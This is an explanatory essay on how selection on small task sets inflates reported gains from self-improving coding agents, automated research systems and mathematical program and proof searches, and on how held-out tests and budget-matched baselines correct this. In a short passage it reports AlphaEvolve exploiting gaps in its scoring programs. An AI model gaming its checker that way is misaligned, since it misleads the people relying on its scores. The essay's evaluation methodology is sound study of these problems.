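With 16 tasks, the excess relative to the original instruction grew over the run, averaging 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in rounds four to ten, and 13.6 after that. It may level off because an instruction that won by luck keeps its lucky score, which later versions have to beat. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, and it limits further inflation but might also block real improvements. Drawing new selection tasks every round removes this obstacle, but it did not raise the final gain in the one setting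 where they tried it, with three runs.

Hu and Tang tested, over whole runs, three stricter rules for accepting changes, which were meant to reject versions that had scored well by luck. None reliably beat greedy acceptance. One rule required a statistically significant improvement. Another, called select-then-confirm, chose the best version on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. The third used results from earlier pilot runs to estimate how much of a measured gain was likely to be real. With 16 tasks, select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points behind greedy acceptance on average, and the rule based on pilot runs ended 2.1 points behind, though neither difference was statistically significant. The significance test reduced the gain on TREC by 7.4 and 12.3 points, because 16 tasks are too few for most real improvements to pass it.

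The inflation persisted when the loop had little left to improve. A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from an instruction that was already competent. In the four runs planned for each type of task, the reported gains with 16 selection tasks were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. Hu and Tang saw the same pattern in GEPA, a widely used program for improving prompts. When GEPA started from its own best earlier result and selected on 16 tasks, its validation scores implied gains of 25 points on both types of task, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so this does not discredit them.

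Hu and Tang also scored the original instruction and the one in use after 19 rounds on 64 tasks that the loop had never used for selection. This check takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop with 16 selection tasks uses on its candidates. Across 151 runs, the loops' reported gains were too high by an average of 10.8 points, and the 64-task check removed that bias.

A single check on 64 tasks was still typically off by about 6 points (the root-mean-square error fell from 15.5 to 5.7), nearly as much as the average true gain of 6.2 points. So 64 tasks are enough to correct an average over many runs, but telling whether one run made modest progress takes a few hundred. The experiments covered only instructions with simple right-or-wrong scoring, so the exact figures may not apply to agents that write code.

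### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own program while its language model stays fixed. The system keeps an archive of every version that can still edit code. Over a run, it creates 80 new versions from parents in this archive, favouring parents with high scores and few offspring.

Testing every agent version on a whole benchmark would cost too much, so Zhang and colleagues test in stages. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, each version first attempts ten tasks, and those that solve more than 40% attempt another 50. On SWE-bench Verified, versions attempt ten tasks and then 50 more. Versions that solve more than 40% of these 60 tasks and rank in the top two attempt another 140.

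On the 50 Polyglot tasks used for selection, the success rate rose from 14.0% for the original agent to 38.0% for the best version. Zhang and colleagues then tested both agents on the full 225-task benchmark, which includes those 50 tasks, and the agents scored 14.2% and 30.7%. Subtracting the 50 tasks gives estimates of about 14% and 29% for the other 175.

| Polyglot tasks | Original agent | Best version | Gain |
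|---|---|---|---|
| 50 selection tasks | 7 solved (14.0%) | 19 solved (38.0%) | 24.0 points |
| All 225 tasks | 32 solved (14.2%) | 69 solved (30.7%) | 16.4 points |
| The other 175 tasks | 25 solved (14.3%) | 50 solved (28.6%) | 14.3 points |

The estimated gain on the other tasks is therefore about 14 points, which doubles the success rate but is well below 24 points. The original agent did equally well on both groups of tasks, so the 50 were not unusually easy for it.

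The subtraction assumes that both agents solved as many of the 50 tasks in the full test as they had before. If Zhang and colleagues reran those tasks, the best version probably solved fewer than 19, since some of its earlier luck came from the model's random choices. More of its 69 successes would then have come from the other 175 tasks. If it solved 16 of the 50, for example, its gain on the other tasks would be 16 points.

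The ten screening tasks shift the estimate in the opposite direction. One of them is also among the 50, so the other nine are among the 175. The best version had to solve at least five of the ten to pass screening, so it solved at least four of those nine. If the original agent solved one of the nine, in line with its average, the gain on the 166 tasks not used in selection is between 10 and 13 points.

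Sampling error matters more than either assumption. If the two agents' results were independent, the 14.3-point gain would have a standard error of 4.3 points and a 95% interval from about 6 to 23. The true standard error depends on how many tasks only one of the agents solved, and could be from 2.6 to 4.8 points. A real gain is very likely, but its size is uncertain. The difference between 24 and 14.3 points is in the direction expected from inflation, but it is only about one standard error of that difference, so this one comparison doesn't prove inflation.

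Zhang and colleagues ran the whole loop three times on Polyglot and report an average of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If each run was scored on 50 tasks, the three runs must have solved 19, 21 and 21. The headline run solved 19, so it was not a lucky pick among the repeats. But each run's score comes from the version that did best on its selection tasks, so all three scores could be too high by a similar amount. The small standard deviation shows that the loop is stable, but it doesn't measure that bias.

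On SWE-bench Verified, the best version solved 50.0% of 200 tasks, up from 20.0% for the original agent. All 200 tasks were used to some extent in selecting it. Eight versions reached this final stage, and if they had been equally good, the best score would have been about 5 points too high. Earlier screening on 60 of the same tasks may have added a little more, but selection luck could explain only a small part of the 30-point gain. The model that suggested changes was also given the hidden tests for tasks the agent had failed, which is a subtler concern. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code by hand and found no sign of memorized solutions.

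#### Other benchmarks and other models

Testing on a different benchmark ensures that the loop has never used the tasks. The agent version that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. This gain is strong evidence that the loop found something generally useful, because it is as large as the gain estimated for the version that evolved on Polyglot. The version that evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the original agent, a difference of about one standard error.

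Changing the language model gives mixed results. On SWE-bench, the best version raised the score from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 23.0% to 33.0% with o3-mini, but these were the same 200 tasks used to select it. On Polyglot, where the loop had used o3-mini for testing, the gain nearly vanished with other models. The score rose from 32.0% to 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 35.6% to 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or about three more tasks out of 225 each. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the improvements generalize, but gains this small are well within sampling error. More likely, the new code mostly helped o3-mini with difficulties that the Claude models didn't have. Testing on held-out tasks with the same model cannot reveal this limitation.

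A later experiment found less transfer between benchmarks. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, reran the Darwin Gödel Machine three times with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, selecting on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The score rose from 60.0% to 86.7% on those tasks, but fell slightly on SWE-bench Verified, from 64.0% to 63.3%, and on Polyglot, from 64.0% to 62.7%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a related system that judges a version by how well its descendants do, gained 28.3 points on the selection tasks and about one point on each of the other two benchmarks.

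These results could mean that the 27-point gain was luck, or that the new versions became better at SWE-bench Pro in general but at nothing else. Only unused tasks from SWE-bench Pro could distinguish the two explanations. With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 16.7 points on the selection tasks, 6 on SWE-bench Verified and none on Polyglot. Transfer evidently depends on the model and the benchmark, so one successful transfer test shouldn't replace tests with other models and benchmarks.

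#### Running the archive again

Coding benchmarks grade an agent by running tests on its code, and those tests sometimes give different results on the same code. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) checked whether this inconsistency could have changed which version the Darwin Gödel Machine chose as its best on SWE-bench. They reran the tests on the saved code from 1,929 of the 6,006 evaluations in the published archive, three times with normal computing power and three times with very little.

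The reruns did not change which version was chosen. The best version had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, and the reruns narrowed that lead by at most one task. The new verdicts differed from the recorded ones in only 23 evaluations, or 1.2%, and seven of those differences disappeared on a second machine.

This rules out unreliable grading as an explanation for the winner's lead. But Ding and colleagues reran only the tests, not the agents, so they did not measure whether the same agent would write equally good code on a second attempt. They also left the search history unchanged. A different verdict early in the run could have led to a different parent and different descendants, and the scores behind decisions during the search were probably closer than 100 to 87.

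### Retesting changes on a larger model

When a loop improves a program that trains a model, training a larger model can serve as an unused test of the changes. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which a coding agent edits the program that trains a small language model. After each edit, the program trains the model for a few minutes, and the agent keeps the edit if the model predicts validation text better than before. In one session, the agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20.

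Some of those 20 changes could have been kept by luck. Suppose no change had any effect and the scores varied only by chance. The agent would still keep a change each time its score set a new record. The first change has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the original score, the second has a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. Over 700 changes, the expected number of records is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701, or about 6. Twenty is well above that, so luck is unlikely to explain all the changes, but it could explain several.

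Karpathy then applied the changes to a larger model and reported that together they reduced the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This retest is useful because the larger model is trained from scratch, so a change that was chosen because of a lucky short training run has no advantage. It is also closer to practical use, since people tune small models in order to train large ones. However, testing all the changes together can't show how much each one contributes.

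### Choosing when to stop

Researchers can easily choose a checkpoint from its test scores without noticing, because they usually plot those scores during training. Dang and Ngo (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, trained a small DeepSeek model in three ways and tracked its scores on two mathematics tests, AMC'23 and MATH-500. The scores rose early and later fell. Dang and Ngo released checkpoints from steps 100, 50 and 50 as Open-RS1, Open-RS2 and Open-RS3, and reported results on several tests, including the two they had tracked.

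The original paper reported that accuracy on AMC'23 rose from 63% to 80%, and that one model reached 46.7% on AIME'24. Hochlehnert and colleagues later retested the three checkpoints and found no significant improvement. The highest averages in their retest were 75.0% on AMC'23 and 31.3% on AIME'24. The choice of checkpoint probably explains only part of the difference, because small tests and different evaluation settings also matter. But a checkpoint picked at a high point on a noisy curve is likely to score lower when it is tested again.

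Stopping early can still be a good idea, since long training sometimes harms a model. The team should choose a checkpoint using the selection set, then report held-out scores for both that checkpoint and the last one. If the two scores are close, the choice hardly matters. If the last checkpoint scores much worse, users need to know that the method requires careful stopping.

AI research agents make the same kind of choice among their own solutions. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) tested agents on past Kaggle competitions. Each agent wrote many candidate programs, scored them on validation data, and submitted the one that scored best. Submitting the program with the best test score instead would have raised the agent's medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent.

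That gap is an upper limit on what better selection could achieve, because the program with the best test score also had some luck on the test. Still, it suggests that the agents had often written a better program than the one they submitted. The reported medal rates are fair because test scores played no part in choosing which program to submit, unlike in the AI scientist systems that Luo and colleagues examined, whose choices depended on test results.

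### Loops that keep selection and final scores apart

Some self-improvement loops from 2026 keep the tasks used for selection separate from those used for the final score. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) divides the 225 Polyglot tasks into 16 for predicting which edits will help, 64 for selecting parents and the final agent, and 145 for the held-out score. It divides HumanEval+, a set of 164 short programming problems, into 16, 48 and 100 for the same purposes. A fixed rule returns the version that solved the most selection tasks, or the earliest one if there is a tie, so the researchers don't choose the final agent themselves.

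Over twelve runs per setting, the returned agent beat the original on the held-out tasks by an average of 4.3 or 5.8 points on HumanEval+ and 6.4 or 7.8 on Polyglot, depending on the model. The spread between runs was about 3 to 4 points, so the average gains are clearly larger than chance would produce. They are much smaller than the 24 points that the Darwin Gödel Machine gained on its selection tasks, though the models and starting agents differ too much for a direct comparison.

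In each run of the same study, Darzi and colleagues also picked the best of 96 edits by their scores on the 16 tasks, with four attempts at each. The chosen edits beat the original agent by only 1.6 to 3.2 points on held-out tasks, which shows how little selection on so few tasks can achieve.

Even when a paper describes a separate test set, its reported score may include tasks used for selection. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) says that its agents evolved on ten Polyglot tasks and were tested on 50 unseen ones. But it reports a score of 88.3%, and a single score on 50 tasks must be a multiple of 2%. The figure does fit 53 out of 60, which suggests that it includes the ten tasks used for evolution. If so, the effect on the score is small, because the agent must have solved at least 43 of the other 50, or 86%. The score could also be inflated if several agents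 attempted the 50 tasks and the paper reports the highest scorer, since those tasks would then have been used for selection too.

Ren and colleagues instead avoid the problem by giving their loop no task scores. Their system, ELITE, writes seven modified versions of the agent in each round, compares the code and combines the changes that work well together. Automatic checks confirm only that the new program runs properly. After ten rounds, the agent improved from 60.0% to 85.6% on the 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, averaged over three runs with DeepSeek. It also gained 9.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 5.3 on Polyglot, where the two systems that selected by score gained almost nothing.

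Ren and colleagues also tried a variant that scored the seven versions on 30 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the best. It reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, higher than ELITE, but scored lower than ELITE on the other two benchmarks (70.0% against 73.3%, and 62.0% against 69.3%). We would expect this if selecting by score fits an agent to the selection tasks, but the variant had only one run.

Even when the loop doesn't use scores, researchers can still use them to choose its settings. Ren and colleagues tested ELITE with three, five, seven and nine versions per round, and seven, their default, had the highest average over the three benchmarks. If they chose seven after seeing those results, the benchmark results influenced the setting, but the effect would be small, since seven versions averaged 76.1% and nine averaged 75.6%.

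## Judging generated papers, programs and proofs that were picked for display

Many reports about automated research show a finished paper, program or proof instead of a score. Somebody usually picked it from a larger batch, and readers rarely see the rest. How much the unseen items matter depends on how people can check the one shown.

A program can check some outputs exactly, such as a set of 512 points that is supposed to have no three in a line. In the eight-dimensional grid where mathematicians study this problem, any two points have exactly one third point on their line. The program can therefore go through all 130,816 pairs and check whether the third point is in the set. If it never is, the set is valid. As with a proof in Lean, the system's earlier failures affect only claims about its success rate, cost and autonomy.

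Reviewers often disagree about the same paper, so a team that submits many papers has more chances to have one accepted by generous reviewers.

### The chance that one weak paper gets in

Suppose a workshop accepts any paper that averages at least 6 out of 10 from three reviewers. A system writes papers that deserve a 5, and each reviewer's score differs from that by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The average of three scores then has a standard deviation of 0.87, so a single paper reaches 6 about 12% of the time. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the earlier formula for false successes puts the chance that at least one paper is accepted at 33% for three papers, 73% for ten and 93% for 20.

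The accepted paper would still deserve only a 5, and three new reviewers would accept it 12% of the time. Sending it to a second panel therefore serves the same purpose as testing a chosen agent on unused tasks.

If an expert picks the best of ten drafts before submission, that paper is probably better than a typical draft, and it has only one chance to be accepted by luck. Its acceptance is decent evidence about the paper's quality, but weak evidence about what the system usually writes.

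### How The AI Scientist-v2 got a paper accepted

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Luo and colleagues examined the same system and found that it tended to choose experiments with good test scores.

The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", focuses on negative and unexpected results. Sakana AI, the company behind the system, says in its announcement *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* that the team chose the workshop for its broad range of topics.

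The researchers gave the system the workshop's theme, and it produced about 20 research ideas. They then asked for more applied topics, such as finance and agriculture, and got about 20 more. They picked three ideas that fit the theme and seemed interesting, two from the first batch and one from the second. The system carried out each idea several times with different seeds and wrote a complete manuscript each time. The researchers read them all and submitted the best one for each idea.

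Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three AI-generated papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, roughly in the top 45%, which was enough for acceptance. The other two scored too low to be accepted. The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed with the organizers beforehand.

| Stage | Candidates | Kept | Who chose |
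|---|---|---|---|
| Research ideas | about 40 | 3 | The researchers |
| Complete manuscripts | not stated, at least 6 | 3 | The researchers |
| Submitted papers | 3 | 1 | The workshop's reviewers |

After every stage of experiments in a run, the system also used a language model to pick the best version to continue from. This counts as selection by the loop.

The most important missing number is how many manuscripts the researchers read. In their account of how the paper came about, they report using multiple seeds per idea but don't give the cost of these runs. Multiple seeds means at least six manuscripts, but there could have been 60. If there were five seeds per idea, there were 15 manuscripts. One passed review, two failed, and the other 12 never reached a reviewer, so the share that would have passed could be anything from 1 in 15 to 13 in 15. The system also never ran experiments for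 about 37 of its ideas, and some of those might have turned out worse.

Even for the hand-picked papers, one acceptance in three submissions is weak evidence about the acceptance rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%. Yamada and colleagues put typical workshop acceptance rates at 60–80%. If each paper had a 60% chance of acceptance, there would be a 35% chance that at most one got in, so the result is compatible with papers as good as ordinary submissions. It is also compatible with much worse papers, because even if each had only a 20% chance, there would be a 49% chance that at least one got in.

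The reviews and the team's own inspection also give reasons for caution about the accepted paper. The paper tested a training technique that was supposed to help neural networks combine familiar parts in new ways, and reported that it didn't help. One reviewer who gave it a 6 chose a confidence level that meant they had quite likely not understood central parts of the paper. Yamada and colleagues found in the code that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets. Neither of the two published reviews mentions this overlap. The team also found a caption that misdescribed a plot and a claim that one of the paper's figures contradicted. They still considered the paper a borderline accept for a workshop, but judged none of the three papers good enough for a main conference.

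The researchers openly say they chose the manuscripts. They write that they wanted to see whether the system could produce at least one paper that survives review, "and not what fraction of the time it can do so". They compare themselves to a professor who decides which students' work is ready to submit. The comparison is fair, but a professor who chooses well also raises the group's acceptance rate. The researchers add that they could have avoided the final choice by sending every manuscript to peer review. This would have removed their judgement from the result but given the system more chances at lucky reviews. Readers would then have had even more need to know how many manuscripts there were.

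Nobody edited the text, code or figures of the chosen manuscript, so the claim that an AI system wrote a paper that passed peer review is sound. The claim that the system, left alone, writes papers of that standard can't be supported without the missing numbers. A journal version appeared in *Nature* in 2026, with what Sakana AI calls "several new scaling results". Such results can show whether more computation or better models lead to better papers, but judging the 2025 acceptance still requires knowing how many manuscripts the accepted paper was chosen from.

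### Program searches with a known number of attempts

Researchers who search for mathematical objects have published much better counts. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, in which a language model writes short programs, an evaluator scores the objects the programs build, and the best programs go back to the model as examples to improve on.

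FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three in a line, larger than any known before. Only four of 140 runs (2.9%) found it. A person who ran the search once would almost certainly miss it, and would need about 80 runs for a 90% chance of finding it.

The success rate depends heavily on the problem. Mathematicians also want to know how fast the largest possible sets grow as the number of dimensions increases. They can get a lower bound on this rate by building an "admissible set", which describes how to combine small sets into large ones. All of FunSearch's runs on admissible sets beat the previous best bound, and 60% of the runs on one version of the problem found an admissible set of the largest possible size.

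The final record on that problem also depended on people. The first program that FunSearch found raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Researchers read the program, noticed that it treated some coordinates symmetrically, and restricted the next search to symmetric sets. FunSearch then reached 2.2202. About four-fifths of the improvement came after the researchers had narrowed the search. The paper explains this, but people who read only a headline with the first and last numbers would credit all of the improvement to FunSearch.

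In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch, on 67 problems from the mathematical literature. They set out to report every problem they tried, including those they attempted only briefly. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight.

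The figure of 23 out of 67 doesn't measure AlphaEvolve's chance of making progress on an open problem, because the researchers chose the problems, and most were ones they could turn into a score for the program to improve. This probably raised the success rate. But some of the known results were already the best possible, so no system could have done more than match them.

The list also counts problems, not the attempts at each problem, which varied. Georgiev and colleagues found that they got better at writing prompts with practice, and that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem was using it. In one experiment, they asked for small sets of a certain type (Nikodym sets) within a plane of q² points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. The researchers then told it that a set could leave out about q^1.5 points, which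 is far more when q is large. It immediately started finding better sets and eventually matched that size. The hint included a target but no construction, and nobody could have given it for a problem whose answer was unknown.

Exact checking also works only if the checker tests the right thing. AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited gaps in its scoring programs. For example, a program might check only a finite number of points for a condition that should hold everywhere. A search with more attempts is more likely to find such a gap, so researchers need to check the winning object independently of the score.

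### Proof searches and the cost of the failures

Proofs in Lean have a similar weak point, because Lean verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement but not that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran a proof-writing agent on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, using all 353 statements that a public repository had in Lean at the time. The agent solved nine (2.5%), and a simpler agent later solved the same nine.

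In two of those cases, the agent first found a proof based on one reading of the ambiguous word "density". After people corrected the statements, it solved the corrected versions too. A search through hundreds of statements is likely to turn up such errors, because a misstated problem is often easier than the intended one. Successes therefore need closer checking than failures, and experts on the team checked the statement behind each of the nine.

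The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures (9%) from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. A language model had translated the conjectures into Lean, and the 44 include only those that a manual review found to be correctly stated and previously unproven. The main text omits the number of proofs that failed this review, which would show how much the human filtering contributed.

Tsoukalas and colleagues report a cost of a few hundred dollars per solved problem, but note that this excludes the cost of searching the whole list. If each of the 353 attempts cost $300, the total would be about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each of the nine solutions. The true figure may well be higher, because the agent stopped early when it found a proof but could continue for up to 3,000 episodes when it didn't. In each episode, the model edits the proof and receives error messages from Lean.

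| System | Attempts | Successes | Cost reported | Who chose the problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch, 512-point set | 140 runs | 4 | No price; about a million generated programs for the paper's results | The researchers |
| AlphaEvolve | 67 problems | 23 improved, 36 matched | A few dollars for one simple problem; usually up to a few hours to set up each problem | The researchers, from the literature |
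| Formal proof search, Erdős problems | 353 statements | 9 | A few hundred dollars per solved problem, without the failures | A public repository |
| Formal proof search, number sequences | 492 conjectures | 44 | Not given separately | The researchers, from an online encyclopedia |

The percentages in these rows are not comparable because runs, problems and formal statements are different units. Even the nine Erdős solutions cover only seven numbered problems, because two of them have two parts.

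The proof study also includes collaborations in which people did more of the work. According to Aarhus University, its mathematician Gergely Bérczi identified suitable problems for the agent and validated its solutions. On another problem, from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, the agent first solved a version that Green had not intended. Numerical experiments then suggested a counterexample to the intended version, people stated it in Lean, and the agent proved that it worked. The result is correct, but it should be counted separately from the nine problems from a fixed list that the agent solved on its own.

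### AM, EURISKO and the person reading the output

The question of how to divide credit between a program and the person presenting its results is older than language models. In the mid-1970s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that started with elementary ideas about sets and used a few hundred rules of thumb to define new concepts and look for patterns in them. It arrived at the natural numbers, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. AM could not prove anything or identify which of its concepts were famous. Lenat could watch its output, give concepts their familiar names and steer what it explored, so the published successes partly reflect his judgment.

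Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could also change its own rules of thumb, which makes it an early self-improvement loop. He used it to design fleets for a tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller, which he won in 1981 and 1982. While EURISKO ran, he regularly went through its results, removed rules he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he liked. In his 1983 paper, he credited the first victory about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO, and wrote that neither could have won alone. The split was only his impression, but few later reports on self-improvement even estimate what people contributed.

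In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that the published accounts of Lenat's program AM made it hard to tell which techniques had produced its impressive results. The accounts described a simple, general method, but some of the important steps seemed to depend on special-purpose rules that he had not fully explained. If so, an outsider couldn't know whether the same method would discover anything in another subject.

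Lenat and John Seely Brown replied in the same journal with *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984). They explained that AM worked by making small changes to short Lisp programs, each of which represented a mathematical concept. Lisp is so closely related to mathematics that these changes often produced another meaningful concept. When Lenat tried the same approach on rules of thumb, the changes nearly always produced useless rules.

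This reply is about success rates. It gives a good reason why AM's rate was high in elementary mathematics, but concedes that the rate was very low for inventing better rules for making discoveries, the task that matters most to self-improvement. A list of AM's best discoveries could not have shown that difference.

### Fixing the list before counting

A team that wants to report how often its system succeeds should fix the list of tasks before the first attempt and publish the result for every task on it. It should also record who or what removed candidates at each stage. A new user gets an automatic filter, such as a program that discards every proof Lean rejects, along with the system, but needs a mathematician if one was used to discard the dull proofs. The table for The AI Scientist-v2 would meet this standard if it included the number of manuscripts and the time the researchers spent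 reading them.

A challenge called First Proof followed the first part of this rule in February 2026. Mathematicians chose ten research questions that were unlikely to be in the models' training data, and entrants had a week to solve them with AI. Nobody could add an easier question afterward. Quanta Magazine reports that the models solved more than half, with varying degrees of autonomy. But if that total counts a question as solved when any entrant solved it, the total is again a best-of-many result, and a single system's rate would be lower.

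Publishing the attempts themselves is better still, because other researchers can then check the developers' count. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public service that searches for Lean proofs and makes all its recorded runs available on request.

OpenAI has published a set of case studies in which GPT-5 helped scientists, and calls them "curated illustrations" and "not a systematic sample". They show that the model was useful at least a few times, but a scientist deciding whether to use it can't tell from them how likely it is to help.

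OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports how often agents succeeded at research tasks that OpenAI staff gave them. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success also varied by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. A showcase could have shown only successes at writing such code, although the agents failed at it three times out of four.

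A rate over assigned tasks still depends on which tasks staff choose to assign. Staff presumably learn which tasks the agents handle well and assign more of those, which would raise the rate even if the agents stayed the same. Staff may also become more ambitious and assign harder tasks, which would lower it. Giving the March and October agents the same list of tasks would separate changes in the agents from changes in the assignments.

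### When one success is enough

Researchers who display only their successes can reply that a discovery has to happen only once. A valid set of 512 points is worth having even after 136 unsuccessful runs. The mathematician Terence Tao, who co-wrote the AlphaEvolve study, told Quanta Magazine that AI models were having "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures", but were very good at searching long lists of problems for easy ones. A system that succeeds on only 2% of problems can still be valuable for such searches.

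This defence works if the claim is about the object found, an exact check confirms it, and the failures matter little. It doesn't justify saying that the system usually succeeds or that it works unaided, and it is much weaker when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose a system produces 100 outputs, three of them good, and an exact checker accepts only those three. Reviewers like the ones in the earlier example might accept all three, but they would also accept 12% of the other 97, or about 12 outputs, so four out of five accepted outputs would be bad.

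That difference decides whether rare successes are useful to a self-improvement loop. A loop with an exact checker can run until it finds an improvement and then build on it, so a low success rate only makes it slower and more expensive. A loop that relied on the noisy reviewers would mostly build on mistakes. If people have to pick out the good outputs, their work is part of the loop, and how fast it improves depends on how quickly and how well they can judge those outputs.

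## Giving the comparison method the same number of tries

Suppose the bug-repair team has repeated its loop, tested the final pages on unused tasks and found a real gain over the original page. That gain doesn't show that building each round on the last helps. Each run tested 150 pages, and the team might have gained as much by asking the model for 150 independent rewrites of the original page and keeping the best.

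Few papers give the comparison method the same number of tries. More often, a team spends months tuning its self-improvement loop, then compares it with the original agent or with one run of an older method at its default settings. The difference in results then reflects the extra effort spent on the loop as well as the method itself.

Suppose a self-improvement loop and its baseline are equally good, and the final scores of both vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. By the best-of-N formula, the best of five runs of the loop should beat a single run of the baseline by 1.16 × 3, or about 3.5 points. The loop will also win five times out of six, because each of the six runs is equally likely to score highest. Giving the baseline five runs removes this advantage only if the loop also had five. If the team ran the loop 50 times but reports only five runs, the loop should still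 lead by about 3.3 points.

In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) show how to give both sides the same number of tries. They ran each of 30 harnesses five times and took each harness's best result. To see how often the baseline did as well, they drew five runs at random from a pool of 30 or 100 baseline runs, took the best, and repeated the draw 100,000 times.

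### What has to match

The number of runs is only one of the things that can favour the loop.

| What to match | How a mismatch could favour the bug-repair loop |
|---|---|
| Candidates | The loop tests 150 pages and the baseline tests one. |
| Evaluations | The loop scores each page on 100 tasks and the baseline on ten, so the baseline more often keeps a poor page. |
| Money or time | The loop uses longer prompts, so each of its pages costs more. |
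| Prompts | The loop's prompt includes expert advice about debugging. |
| Search space | The loop can change the agent's tools, and the baseline only its instructions. |
| Tuning | The team tries 16 settings of the loop and uses the baseline's defaults. |
| Reporting rule | The paper compares the loop's best run with the baseline's average. |

A team often can't give two methods both the same number of candidates and the same number of tokens. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured token use in three evolutionary search programs, which use a language model to improve other programs over many rounds. Each new candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while a program written from scratch, as in independent sampling, used 4,000 to 6,000. Evolutionary search used more because its prompts include the program to be edited and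 some earlier ones. A comparison with equal numbers of candidates therefore gave evolutionary search about six times as many tokens as independent sampling.

A comparison that gives the methods different numbers of tries can still be informative if the method with fewer tries wins, since more tries would only have helped it. If the method with more tries wins, the extra tries may be the reason.

### How the better method can depend on the budget

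Some methods do well on the first try, while others need many. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, give a formula for comparing methods at every budget using trials the team has already run. Suppose a team has tried a method B times, with scores v₁ to v_B sorted from lowest to highest. The estimated best score after n trials is

Σ vᵢ × [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ].

The part in brackets is the probability that vᵢ is the highest of n scores drawn at random from the B scores, with repeats allowed. It equals the probability that all n draws are vᵢ or lower, (i/B)ⁿ, minus the probability that all are lower than vᵢ, ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ.

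Suppose a steady baseline scored 47, 49, 50, 51 and 53 in five trials, and a more erratic loop scored 38, 41, 46, 54 and 61. For n = 2, the weights on the five scores, from lowest to highest, are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, which gives an expected best score of 51.1 for the baseline and 52.7 for the loop.

| Trials | Baseline | Loop | Baseline, corrected | Loop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
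| 1 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| 2 | 51.1 | 52.7 | 51.4 | 53.9 |
| 3 | 51.7 | 55.3 | 52.1 | 57.4 |
| 5 | 52.3 | 58.0 | 53.0 | 61.0 |

The loop is better for anyone who can run more than one trial, but a user who can run only one should expect to score 2 points lower with the loop than with the baseline. Comparing the best score of each method gives the loop a gain of 8 points. A paper that compared the loop's best score with the baseline's average would report a gain of 11.

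The last two columns use the corrected formula from *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020). The original formula's estimates are slightly too low on average because it can draw the same trial twice. The corrected version averages the best score over every set of n different trials. In one of the paper's tests, with 25 trials per method, the uncorrected formula ranked the wrong neural network first at budgets of 20 to 25 trials.

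Neither formula can predict results for more trials than the team ran. Both also assume the trials are independent, so they don't apply if somebody adjusted the settings by hand after each result. With only a few trials, the curve is very uncertain, and *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) provides a way to draw confidence bands around it. The curve also mixes real variation in quality with noise in the scoring. A method with noisier scores will appear to improve faster with more trials, so the team still has to retest each method's winner on unused tasks.

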